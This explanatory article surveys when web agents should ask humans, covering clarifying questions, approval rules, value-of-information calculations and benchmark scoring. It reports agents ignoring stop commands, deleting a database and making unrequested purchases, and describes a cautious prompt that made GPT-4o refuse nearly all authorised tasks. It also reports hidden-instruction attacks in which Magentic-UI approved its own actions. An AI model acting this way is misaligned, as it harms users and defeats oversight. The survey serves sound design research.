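# When an autonomous web agent should ask a human: decision rules, user preferences and how both are tested

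## How a web agent works and where a human can come in

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by reading web pages, clicking, and filling in and submitting forms. Typical tasks are shopping, job searches and travel bookings. The person gives an instruction in ordinary language, and a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses the actions. At each step the agent can go ahead on its own or stop and bring in the human, and nobody has settled how it should choose. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents have no principled account of when and why people intervene, so they make decisions the user cared about without asking and also ask for confirmations the user did not need.

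*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma et al., 2025) gives an example of such a task: "Book a flight to New York next weekend within my budget". In the paper's example, the agent searches, refines the options and completes the booking with no further intervention from the user. That is optimistic, because the instruction doesn't include a departure city, a budget figure or a choice among New York's several airports. "Next weekend", said on a Thursday, could also mean either of two weekends. An underspecified request is one that, like this, omits something the right outcome depends on. The agent may find some of the missing details in a saved address or a calendar, but others are known only to the traveller.

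### The loop, and the openings in it

A web agent repeatedly observes a page, proposes an action and executes it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares the three main forms of *observation*: a screenshot, the page's underlying structure (the DOM), and its accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the buttons, links and text boxes with their labels. Many agents combine them. The form matters for deferring to a human because an agent can only ask about what it has noticed. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to see the rest of the page, which may well include a line reading "non-refundable".

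The model then proposes an action. In the agent that *WebFovea* (2026) describes, the model receives the text of its earlier thoughts and actions along with the five latest screenshots, and replies with one thought and one action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Ordinary software called the harness, rather than the model, performs the action in the browser and returns the result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same cycle, except that a single reply can contain several actions, which the application runs in order before the model receives the updated screen. In that design, a person who wants to check each click has to do so before the batch runs.

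Suppose the agent opens an airline's site and types "New York" into the destination field. The site offers JFK, LaGuardia and Newark. The agent could now ask a clarifying question, which is a request for information about what the user wants. It could have asked about the budget before opening the browser, but the question about airports arose only when the site listed them. Asking questions is one method of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a user wants. An agent can also show options or watch what the user corrects.

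The traveller answers, the agent picks a fare and fills in the names, and the next proposed action is a click on "Pay now". Since the model only proposes actions, the harness can hold this one before it is carried out. In the product described in Google's *Computer use*, the model's reply may include a safety decision that classes the action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Asking for confirmation is an approval request, meaning a request for permission to carry out one specific action. If the user refuses, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the application does not execute the action, and it may send the model other feedback or end the session. If the user agrees, the application executes the action, sends back a new screenshot and the current web address, and the loop repeats.

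Then the bank asks for a code from the traveller's phone. The agent cannot supply it, so it hands the browser over to the human (takeover), who enters the code and returns control to the agent (handback). The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent, lists the states that should trigger such a stop, including logins, captchas and payment authentication. Its rule for a temporary takeover is that the agent pauses, waits for the user to finish the step, and resumes if possible.

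Questions, approval requests and handovers are all forms of deferral, in which the agent chooses to stop and bring in the human. The traveller can also step in unasked, for example on seeing the agent click Newark. An intervention is any act of stepping into the agent's work, whether or not the agent invited it. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the agent at step *t* has an observation oₜ (a screenshot and an accessibility tree) and proposes an action âₜ, and yₜ equals 1 if the human intervenes at that step and 0 if not. The notation allows an intervention at every step, but in practice the user may have no time to stop the agent, or may try and fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which classified 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents and chatbots. A coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a production database and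 its backups in about nine seconds. An agent built on OpenClaw kept mass-deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. When a step can't be undone, an agent that stops first protects the user better than the freedom to step in does.

### Three reasons to defer

An agent may need the human because it does not know what the user wants, lacks the authority to act, or cannot do the step. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) matches such gaps to responses. When information is missing, the agent should ask for exactly the missing item. When authority is missing, it should prepare everything, state what it is about to do and what will change, and wait for explicit approval. The paper also describes a verification gap, where the agent cannot confirm the current state, for example when it has clicked "Pay now" but the page shows no receipt. The agent should then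 make one limited check, such as opening the list of bookings, and hand over to the human only if that check is inconclusive.

Confusing the reasons for asking leads to trouble, because an agent may treat an answer to a question as approval to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), on customer-service agents, starts from the principle that missing context is not permission. A customer who gives a reason for a cancellation has supplied a detail but has not yet agreed to cancel. In that system, a confirmation lets the agent carry out one action once, provided the action has not changed. Under the same rules, a traveller who answers "Newark" has not approved a charge of $480, and if the fare rises to $510 before the agent clicks to buy, any approval of the $480 fare no longer holds.

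A user can also permit something they didn't want, as when a traveller approves payment for the wrong flight. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) goes further and argues that a system can never confirm that it did what the user intended, even afterwards, because it can't observe the user's state of mind and later feedback is influenced by how things turned out. This argument seems more persuasive for tastes than for facts, since the traveller can say which airport she meant.

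Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, builds a similar separation into the agent itself. At each step the model rates its confidence that the proposed action is right and, separately, its uncertainty from 0 to 1 about whether the request is complete. A single confidence score could be low because the site lists two hundred similar flights or because the user never named a departure city, and only the missing city calls for a question. The agent asks when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

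### Missed and needless deferral

A missed deferral happens when the agent goes ahead where it should have asked. Wang and colleagues give a clear example. A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen on Instacart for about $31 on his card.

A needless deferral is a stop where the answer would not have changed or improved the outcome, such as when the agent asks which day although the traveller wrote "Saturday the 14th". *LHAW* (2026) uses a narrower definition: a question about information that the testers did not remove or that the task clearly states. The wider definition above also covers questions that the instruction leaves open but whose answers make no difference, such as which of two sites to use when both sell the same seat at the same price. Such a question has no value of information, which is the expected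 improvement in the final decision from learning the answer.

When an agent decides whether to ask based on an imperfect estimate of doubt, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A lower threshold makes it ask more often, both when a request is missing something and when it is complete. Matsnev tried three thresholds with GPT-5.1 on simulated household chores, half of them missing a detail. At 0.25 the agent asked in 62.1% of the incomplete tasks, and 90.0% of the tasks in which it asked were incomplete. At 0.75 the second figure rose to 98.9%, but the agent asked in only 3.7% of the incomplete tasks, too few for the improvement to mean much. On a simulated shopping site, raising the threshold did not make the questions better placed. The share of well-placed questions went from 37.5% to 26.7% to 30.0%, compared with about 50% for asking at random, so the estimate carried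 too little information for a different threshold to fix it.

Telling the model to be careful can have the same lopsided effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested GPT-4o on simulated personnel and server-administration tasks. In 120 hazardous tasks it should have stopped, and in 24 authorised tasks the user had supplied everything it needed, including approval. With no special instruction, it stopped in 53.3% of the hazardous tasks and completed 79.2% of the authorised ones. With a cautionary prompt, it stopped in 83.3% of the hazardous tasks but completed only one of the 24 authorised ones (4.2%), and it kept asking for consent that the user had already given.

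Better judgment about when to ask can reduce both errors, whereas moving a threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. Under the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures, and GPT-4o reached 90.0% and 91.7% when a separate check examined each of its tool calls before execution. *CLEAT* (2026) also found, in a test with vague instructions, that methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how well they judged which requests needed a question.

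### What a success score leaves out

Benchmarks for web agents commonly score the end result. WebArena compares the final state of a test website with the expected one. If the hidden right answer is Newark, an agent that guesses Newark gets full marks, and so does an agent that asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of coding benchmarks, and it applies directly to web benchmarks too. Guessing may even score higher, since WebArena limits the number of steps and, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note, an agent that spends turns on checking may run out. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that current graders give the same zero to a web agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

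Averaging success over many tasks only partly helps to detect guessing. An agent that guesses between two equally likely airports would fail half the time, which would lower its average. But the usual benchmarks give complete instructions, so the agent has little to guess. When instructions do leave something out, a low average could come from wrong guesses or from clicking errors, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

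To score an agent's decision about whether to ask, testers need to label each case by whether it called for a question. For example, four of ten bookings might lack information the agent should ask for.

| | Request had a gap | Request was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 3 | 2 (needless deferrals) |
| Agent went ahead | 1 (missed deferral) | 4 |

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that the task called for, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of real gaps that the agent asked about, here 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, which drops sharply if either one is low. In an extreme case given by Trinh and colleagues, an agent that asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of them has 80% recall and 8% precision, for an F1 of 14.5%, compared with a plain average of 44%.

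Accuracy is a less useful measure when interventions are rare. In the test recordings of Guo and colleagues, people stepped in at about one step in seven, so a rule that never calls the user is correct at 85.3% of steps but has an F1 of zero for interventions. A rule that calls the user at every step is correct at 14.7% of steps and has an F1 of 0.257.

F1 treats a missed deferral and a needless one as equally bad, so buying an unwanted $480 ticket lowers the score as much as asking the user for an unnecessary click. F1 scores from different tests also can't be compared, because Matsnev counts whole tasks, Guo and colleagues count single steps, and Trinh and colleagues calculate precision over questions and recall over gaps.

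A test in which agents ask questions also needs someone to answer them. Researchers often use a simulated user, a language model with access to a hidden goal or profile. Matsnev's version is very simple and answers any request for clarification on an incomplete task with the full original goal. Trinh and colleagues have a model compare each question with a list of known gaps and return either the missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the simulated user converses freely, which leaves more room for error. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated user broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on such tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

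Another reason to be cautious about simulated users is that they behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information up front and pushed back less when things went wrong. If a simulated user gives the departure city without being asked, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for it.

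## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that is unsure what the user wants has to weigh how much an answer might improve the outcome against the trouble of giving it. Decision theory has a standard calculation for this, which Raiffa and Schlaifer developed for business problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the other usual source. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to language-model agents.

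### The calculation

The agent starts with a list of things the user might want. Call each possibility θ. The agent gives each one a probability b(θ), and these probabilities together make up its *belief*. It also needs a utility U(θ, a), which is a number for how good the outcome is if the user wants θ and the agent takes action a. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For every action, average its utility over the possibilities, weighted by the belief: EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).
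2. Take the highest of these averages. This is V(b), the value of acting now.
3. For a candidate question q, go through the possible answers y. Each answer would change the belief to a new one, b_y, and the best action under that belief would be worth V(b_y).
4. Average those values by how likely each answer is: V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y).
5. Subtract the value of acting now: VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b). This is the value of information.

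Each question also takes the user some effort, c. The agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c and asks it if the difference is above zero. Otherwise it acts. After each answer, it updates its belief and repeats the calculation.

Suppose an agent infers from a traveller's request that there is a 70% chance she wants the cheapest fare and a 30% chance she wants a nonstop flight. Booking the right flight scores 10 points, and asking a question subtracts 1. In one case, the two flights are so similar that booking the wrong one still scores 9. In the other, the wrong flight makes her miss a wedding and scores −20.

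| | Wrong booking worth 9 | Wrong booking worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Book the cheapest fare now | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Book the nonstop now | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 |
| Ask, then book what she wants | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the answer | 10 − 9.7 = 0.3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Value minus cost of asking | −0.7 | 8 |
| Decision | Book the cheapest | Ask |

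The decision flips when the wrong booking is worth about 6.7, since the answer is then worth exactly what it costs.

The answer here removes all doubt about which flight she wants, which a vaguer question wouldn't do. Suppose the agent instead asks whether she minds a long journey. A traveller who wants a nonstop flight says yes 90% of the time, and one who wants the cheapest fare says yes 20% of the time. A "yes" then raises the probability of nonstop from 30% to only 66%, so the agent will still sometimes book the wrong flight. With the wedding at stake, this question is worth 3.9 instead of 9. It would still be worth asking, but the calculation shows that the direct question is better.

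According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question cannot have positive value if the answer would not change the agent's belief, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. An approval request can therefore be worth making even when the answer reveals nothing new about the traveller's tastes, because it can change what the agent is authorised to do.

### One level of confidence, two right decisions

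A common alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent asks whenever its confidence in its best guess is below a fixed level. The agent's confidence is 70% in both columns of the table. Any threshold above 70% makes it ask in both cases, and any other threshold makes it ask in neither, so no threshold gives the right decision in both.

The threshold would have to rise with L, the loss from a mistake. In a two-way choice like this one, where the human's answer removes all uncertainty, the value of information is (1 − p) × L, where p is the agent's confidence. The agent should ask whenever this value exceeds c, the loss from asking, which means whenever p is below 1 − c/L. If c is 1 and L is 30, the threshold is 96.7%. If L is also 1, the threshold is zero and the agent should never ask.

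Another alternative is to ask the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and call the expected reduction the question's *information gain*. Suppose our traveller is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, but the airline assigns seats itself. Asking about the seat would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the fare would remove 0.88 bits. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the seat first, even though the answer can't change the booking.

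Stopping rules based on entropy have the same weakness. The agent keeps asking until it is certain enough, whether or not the remaining uncertainty affects the booking.

### An early version in email software

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on to the Outlook email program that decided whether to ask the user before acting. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open the calendar with a draft appointment without asking.

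Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the system does and whether the user wanted the action. Each option's expected utility is then a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wanted the action, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. The best option changes from doing nothing to asking at a lower threshold, and from asking to acting at a higher one.

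As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0.2 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.85 and 0.6 in the same two cases, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.8. The system should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the action is below 27%, ask if it is between 27% and 73%, and act if it is higher. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window might be worth 0 instead of 0.2, which would raise the upper threshold to 80%. LookOut's thresholds came from the utilities, so they could change with the situation.

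Horvitz's calculation uses a preset value for asking, whereas the value-of-information rule calculates that value from what the agent would do after each possible answer. A preset value is enough when the agent always asks the same question, such as "Shall I schedule this?" A web agent that must choose between asking about the airport, the date and the budget needs the value-of-information rule.

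LookOut could also do part of a task instead of asking a question or completing the whole task. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle is to do less, but do it correctly. A booking agent might similarly show three suitable flights and stop there.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

LookOut had to recognise only one goal and used a classifier trained for it. A web agent may receive any request, so Dong and colleagues get the probabilities by prompting a language model. In their flight task, for example, they ask the model how likely the user is to prefer a lower price, prefer a higher one, or not care, with the three probabilities adding up to 1.

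The model also generates the questions, which must be yes/no or multiple choice to keep the list of answers short. For each possible intent, it predicts how a user with that intent would reply. Weighting these replies by the belief gives the probability of each answer. To see how an answer would change the belief, the program adds the question and an imagined answer to the conversation and prompts the model for its probabilities again. None of this requires training.

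*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, REVOIR, for requests whose possible meanings are not listed in advance. In its question-answering test, a model writes five hypotheses about the user's intent in ordinary language and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions and simulates one reply to each question under each hypothesis. A model also supplies the utilities by judging how well a draft answer would satisfy each hypothesized intent.

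Dong and colleagues use "value of information" for the improvement an answer brings, but in REVOIR it means the total expected value after the answer. In the wedding case, the improvement is 9 and the total is 10. REVOIR subtracts the cost of asking from 10 and compares the result, 9, with the value of acting now, 1, so both methods reach the same decision.

### Acting first and being corrected

REVOIR treats the conversation as an *assistance game*, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A user and an assistant share a single reward, which depends on an intent that only the user knows. The user opens with a request and the two then take turns. The effort of reading, answering and correcting reduces the shared reward. Because the reward is shared, the assistant benefits from learning the user's intent, and everything the user says or corrects is evidence about it.

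If mistakes can be corrected, an agent can find out what the user wants by acting instead of asking. Suppose the traveller can cancel without charge, and the time and annoyance of correcting a wrong booking count as a loss of 2. Booking the cheapest fare straight away is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should book. If the loss were 5, booking first would be worth only 8.5 and the agent should ask.

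For this comparison, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction by subtracting the weight of the leading hypothesis from one, which would give 30% here. In one version of the tests, the assistant's answer ends the conversation, and in another the user can correct it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while the others needed more.

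The simulated user in that test sends a correction whenever an answer misses what the user intended, but a real traveller may not notice that a flight leaves from the wrong airport until the cancellation period is over. Some web actions can't be reversed, which is one reason designers set approval rules for them.

### How the rule does against simpler ones

Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

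- Guess one of 100 animals by yes/no questions, where a correct guess earns 1.
- Diagnose one of 15 conditions, starting from real chats between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis earns 10.
- Predict which of three flights a user will prefer, after seeing the user's choices in five earlier rounds.
- Buy a product on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from a request with details removed ("buy a t-shirt" instead of a red Adidas one in medium). GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1 against the product in the original data.

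They compared the value-of-information method with four simpler strategies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to decide for itself, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. If a strategy had an adjustable setting, they tried several values and used the best one. This gave those strategies an advantage, because the best setting varied with the task and the penalty for asking a question, and someone deploying an agent wouldn't know it in advance. They report that the value-of-information method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions.

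Two examples show the effect of the stakes. In an animal game, both methods correctly guessed an alpaca, but the threshold method (set at 90%) went on to a 17th question, while the value-of-information agent stopped at the eighth. In a diagnosis, the threshold method reached 90% confidence at the ninth question and gave the wrong condition. The value-of-information agent still assigned a high value to further questions and stopped at the 13th with a different diagnosis. These examples are hand-picked, but they show the same contrast as the flight table.

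The total of 18 looks somewhat generous next to the paper's own tables. The largest reported lead is 1.36 points (5.01 against 3.65), for Gemini on the two guessing games with a penalty of 0.05 per question, but a fuller table lists a lead of 0.26 for the same model, games and penalty. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 and the best threshold 11.49, but allowing up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. At a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored about zero. The rule is meant to prevent this, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions.

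WebShop is the only one of the four tasks that involves using a website, and the method had no clear advantage there. With GPT-4.1 and a low penalty for asking, it tied with the best confidence threshold at 0.60, compared with 0.54 for never asking. With a higher penalty, it scored 0.52, just below the best threshold (0.53) and never asking (0.54). Gemini's results were about as close. The method's practical benefit for web shopping is that it doesn't require a search for the right threshold.

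Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the clearest comparison with information gain, because they ran the same system but replaced its reward with reduction in uncertainty. They tested both versions on CondAmbigQA, 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55, after 5.6 questions on average, while the information-gain version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. When users could correct answers, the information-gain version scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57) but needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Scores on this task span a narrow range, from roughly 0.50 to 0.56 for answering without asking anything, depending on the model, to only about 0.62 for a model that has seen the right answer. The saving in questions is therefore more convincing than the gain in quality.

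The larger gain came in ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for types of user it had examples of and 56.0% for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six points. The examples in its prompt probably explain much of that lead. Without them, it satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% respectively, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh as many questions.

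The ADAPT comparison tested REVOIR and the baselines under slightly different conditions. The baseline figures come from the benchmark's original paper, and REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before making a plan. But it used the benchmark's own scoring formula as its utility, applied to the preferences it had inferred, and an agent working for a real person has no such formula.

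More reasoning may not help a model decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions and decides for itself whether to ask. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers attribute this to models using the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they have understood it. Most of the models tested were small, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest ones.

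Language models simulated the users in the REVOIR experiments. In 72 of 89 CondAmbigQA cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer. No one has yet tested whether real people would find REVOIR's questions worth answering.

### Where the utilities and costs come from

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to supply U and c. In the guessing games, the researchers decided that an animal was worth 1 and a diagnosis 10. A shopper never tells the agent that a wrong flight would be worth −20, yet the decision in the flight example depends entirely on that number.

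These utilities are easier to debate than a threshold of 0.9 because they describe how good or bad each outcome is. People can see that missing a wedding is worse than taking a slightly longer flight, and a rough figure is often enough. In the example, the agent asks if the wrong booking has any value below 6.7. LookOut had default utilities that users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly instead. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies some set of utilities.

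The burden a question places on the user is no easier to quantify. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question, which they describe as a first approximation. In REVOIR's question-answering version, the user sets how many words she is willing to read and write per message, and any message within those limits counts as no burden. Ten short questions would therefore count as no burden, though few people in the middle of a meeting would agree.

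Timing also affects how much a question burdens the user. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar, and found that the preferred delay grew with the length of the message, so LookOut waited longer on longer messages. A web agent that applies the same penalty to every question, whenever it asks, has no reason to wait for a better moment.

### When the model's belief is wrong

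The calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are accurate. In the wedding case, suppose the model puts the probability of "cheapest fare" at 97% when it should be 70%. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.9, less than the cost of 1, so it books without asking. The true expected value of that booking is 1, while the expected value of asking was 9. The opposite error would produce needless questions.

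Dong and colleagues compared the model's stated probabilities with how often its top guess was right. The two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where the stakes were higher. Shopping gives further reason for doubt, since on Matsnev's simulated site the model's uncertainty about the request was worse than chance as a guide to when to ask.

The agent's list of hypotheses may also leave out some possibilities. REVOIR uses five hypotheses at a time in its question-answering test. If the traveller uses a wheelchair and none of the hypotheses includes that, a question about accessibility has no calculated value, however badly the trip would go without it. A broad question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" could reveal the need, but the method would assign it little value because it simulates replies only from users who fit the existing hypotheses.

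Prompting the model again for each updated belief causes a less obvious problem. In probability theory, the beliefs after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, must average to the belief before asking. An answer can therefore never have negative value, since the agent could ignore it, and it has no value if every answer leads to the same action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this. But a language model's probabilities may not average out this way. Suppose it starts at 70% for the cheapest fare, and would move to 90% after one answer and 75% after the other, with both answers equally likely. These figures are inconsistent, because confidence shouldn't rise whatever the user says. The agent would book the cheapest fare after either answer, so the question is worthless, but in the wedding case the calculation gives it a value of 3.75. This kind of error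 may be why Dong and colleagues' agent asked too much when the penalty for asking was high, although they don't report a test of it.

### Looking only one question ahead

Both methods compare acting now with asking one question and then acting. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it overlooks questions that are useful only together. Suppose a safe choice of flight is worth 5. Another flight is worth 10 if the traveller can leave on Friday and is happy with Newark, and worth nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding. If the agent asks only about Friday, even a "yes" leaves the second flight with an expected value of 5, no better than the safe one, so the answer has no value. The same is true of asking only about Newark. With both answers, the expected result rises to 6.25, a gain of 1.25. If each question reduces the result by 0.5 and the agent asks the second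 only after a "yes" to the first, the expected reduction is 0.75, so asking is worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would ask neither.

On the web, the agent can also keep working and ask later. Searching for flights doesn't commit the traveller to anything, and the results may show that the nonstop flight is also the cheapest. If that happens half the time, an agent that searches first avoids half the questions it would otherwise ask. A rule that only weighs asking now against finishing now leaves out this option. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR isn't yet designed to mix questions freely with actions that don't end the task, as a web agent does throughout its work.

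Waiting can also make an answer less useful, because the agent may do work that depends on the missing detail. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t: VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)), where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer was worth 9 at the start and 60% of the actions so far depend on a guess, it is now worth at most 3.6. The formula fits best when the agent can't undo those actions. It fits less well when the agent has only filled in a form for the wrong flight, because the agent can clear the form.

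They then measured the effect on 84 tasks that were missing information. The agents couldn't ask for it. Instead, the researchers supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task's normal length, so the results show how much the information helped at each point, whether or not the agent would have thought to request it. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

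On short software-tool tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, information about the goal quickly lost its value. Agents solved 40% of these tasks without it, 78% when they received it 10% of the way through, 50% when they received it 30% of the way through, and 39% when they received it 70% of the way through. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. Agents solved 46% of tasks when they received it at the earliest point, 36% when they received it halfway through, and 33% when they never received it.

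In code repair, by contrast, late information still helped. Agents solved 46% of the tasks with an unclear goal when nobody told them what was missing, and 71% when they found out 90% of the way through. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that information after the middle of a task leaves agents worse off than never having it. Of the three benchmarks, TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with web pages, databases and other tools, is closest to a web agent's work. The timing of goal information made no reliable difference there, but agents solved only 20% of those tasks even with complete instructions, which left little room for any effect to appear.

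Gulati and colleagues also ran three models from late 2025 on TheAgentCompany, for 100 sessions each, and let them ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2's questions were more specific than Claude's, but it succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures can't show whether the questions helped.

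## Approval rules for risky actions

Approval rules consider only the action the agent is about to take, and require a human's approval if it seems risky. Unlike the value-of-information rule, they don't need a number for how bad each mistake would be. Designers have tried several ways of recognising risky actions: sorting actions by whether the user could undo them, giving each one a risk score, and training the agent to recognise when it should ask a question.

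### Can the user undo it?

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files for a user. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI*, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. A component called the action guard checks the label before the action runs. Suppose the agent is booking a flight for our traveller:

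- **It scrolls down the list of fares.** Scrolling is never irreversible, so the guard lets it run.
- **It clicks a button.** A click may be irreversible, so the guard sends it to a judge, which is a language model that also receives the history of the session. The judge's prompt asks whether the action could affect safety or security, be hard to undo, affect privacy or data, or affect other people. A single yes means the traveller must approve. "Pay now" should therefore go to her, while a click that only moves the cursor to the date box should not. If the judge is unsure, its instructions are to require approval.
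- **It uploads a scan of her passport.** Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks her directly, without using the judge.

This saves time because only actions in the middle class need a call to a model. It also makes the labels important, because actions labelled "never" don't reach the judge.

Reversibility is a sensible criterion, but the type of action doesn't determine whether the user can easily correct a mistake. The same click buys a refundable ticket on one site and a non-refundable one on another, and the judge can tell them apart only if the fare conditions have appeared in the session. Undoing an action may also leave the harm in place. The traveller can delete her passport scan from the airline's site, but she can't know who has already copied it. Conversely, many irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a hotel a "thanks" message. The judge's questions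 about privacy and other people cover some of these cases, so its test is broader than reversibility.

### How Magentic-UI performed

Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the system in four ways, none of which measured how often the judge let a risky click through or stopped a harmless one. They switched approvals off for the standard benchmarks, so Magentic-UI's score of 82.2% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, measures only how well the agent browses.

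The next experiment paired the agent with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with short factual answers. The agent ran on GPT-4o and answered 30.3% correctly on its own. One simulated user was a stronger model, o4-mini. Another was GPT-4o with access to the benchmark's human-written solution steps for each question. Both commented on the agent's plan, helped when it was stuck, and supplied an answer if it had none.

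| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With the stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had the solution steps | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent made few requests for help, but in the version with solution steps it also relied on the user for the final answer in 18% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. That claim seems too strong, because few people who delegate a question already have written steps for answering it. The test also has little bearing on approvals, since looking up a fact rarely involves paying for something or sending a message.

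In a study with 12 people, each participant ran three tasks at once, including a pizza order, in an hour-long session. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six saw no need to approve an item before it went into the shopping cart, which fits the reversibility criterion because a shopper can empty a cart. Two preferred more approvals than were needed. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, which would suit a traveller who wants the proposed flight but a different seat. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified, so the same system can request too many approvals and ask too few questions.

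In the last evaluation, the researchers tried 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the default settings. This result can't be attributed to the action guard alone, because the system also asked users to approve plans, ran in isolated containers and used a browser without the user's logins. When the researchers disabled the protections, hidden instructions led the agent to log in to its own control interface and approve its own actions. An approval rule therefore also depends on preventing the agent from using the approval controls.

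### A threshold with a guarantee

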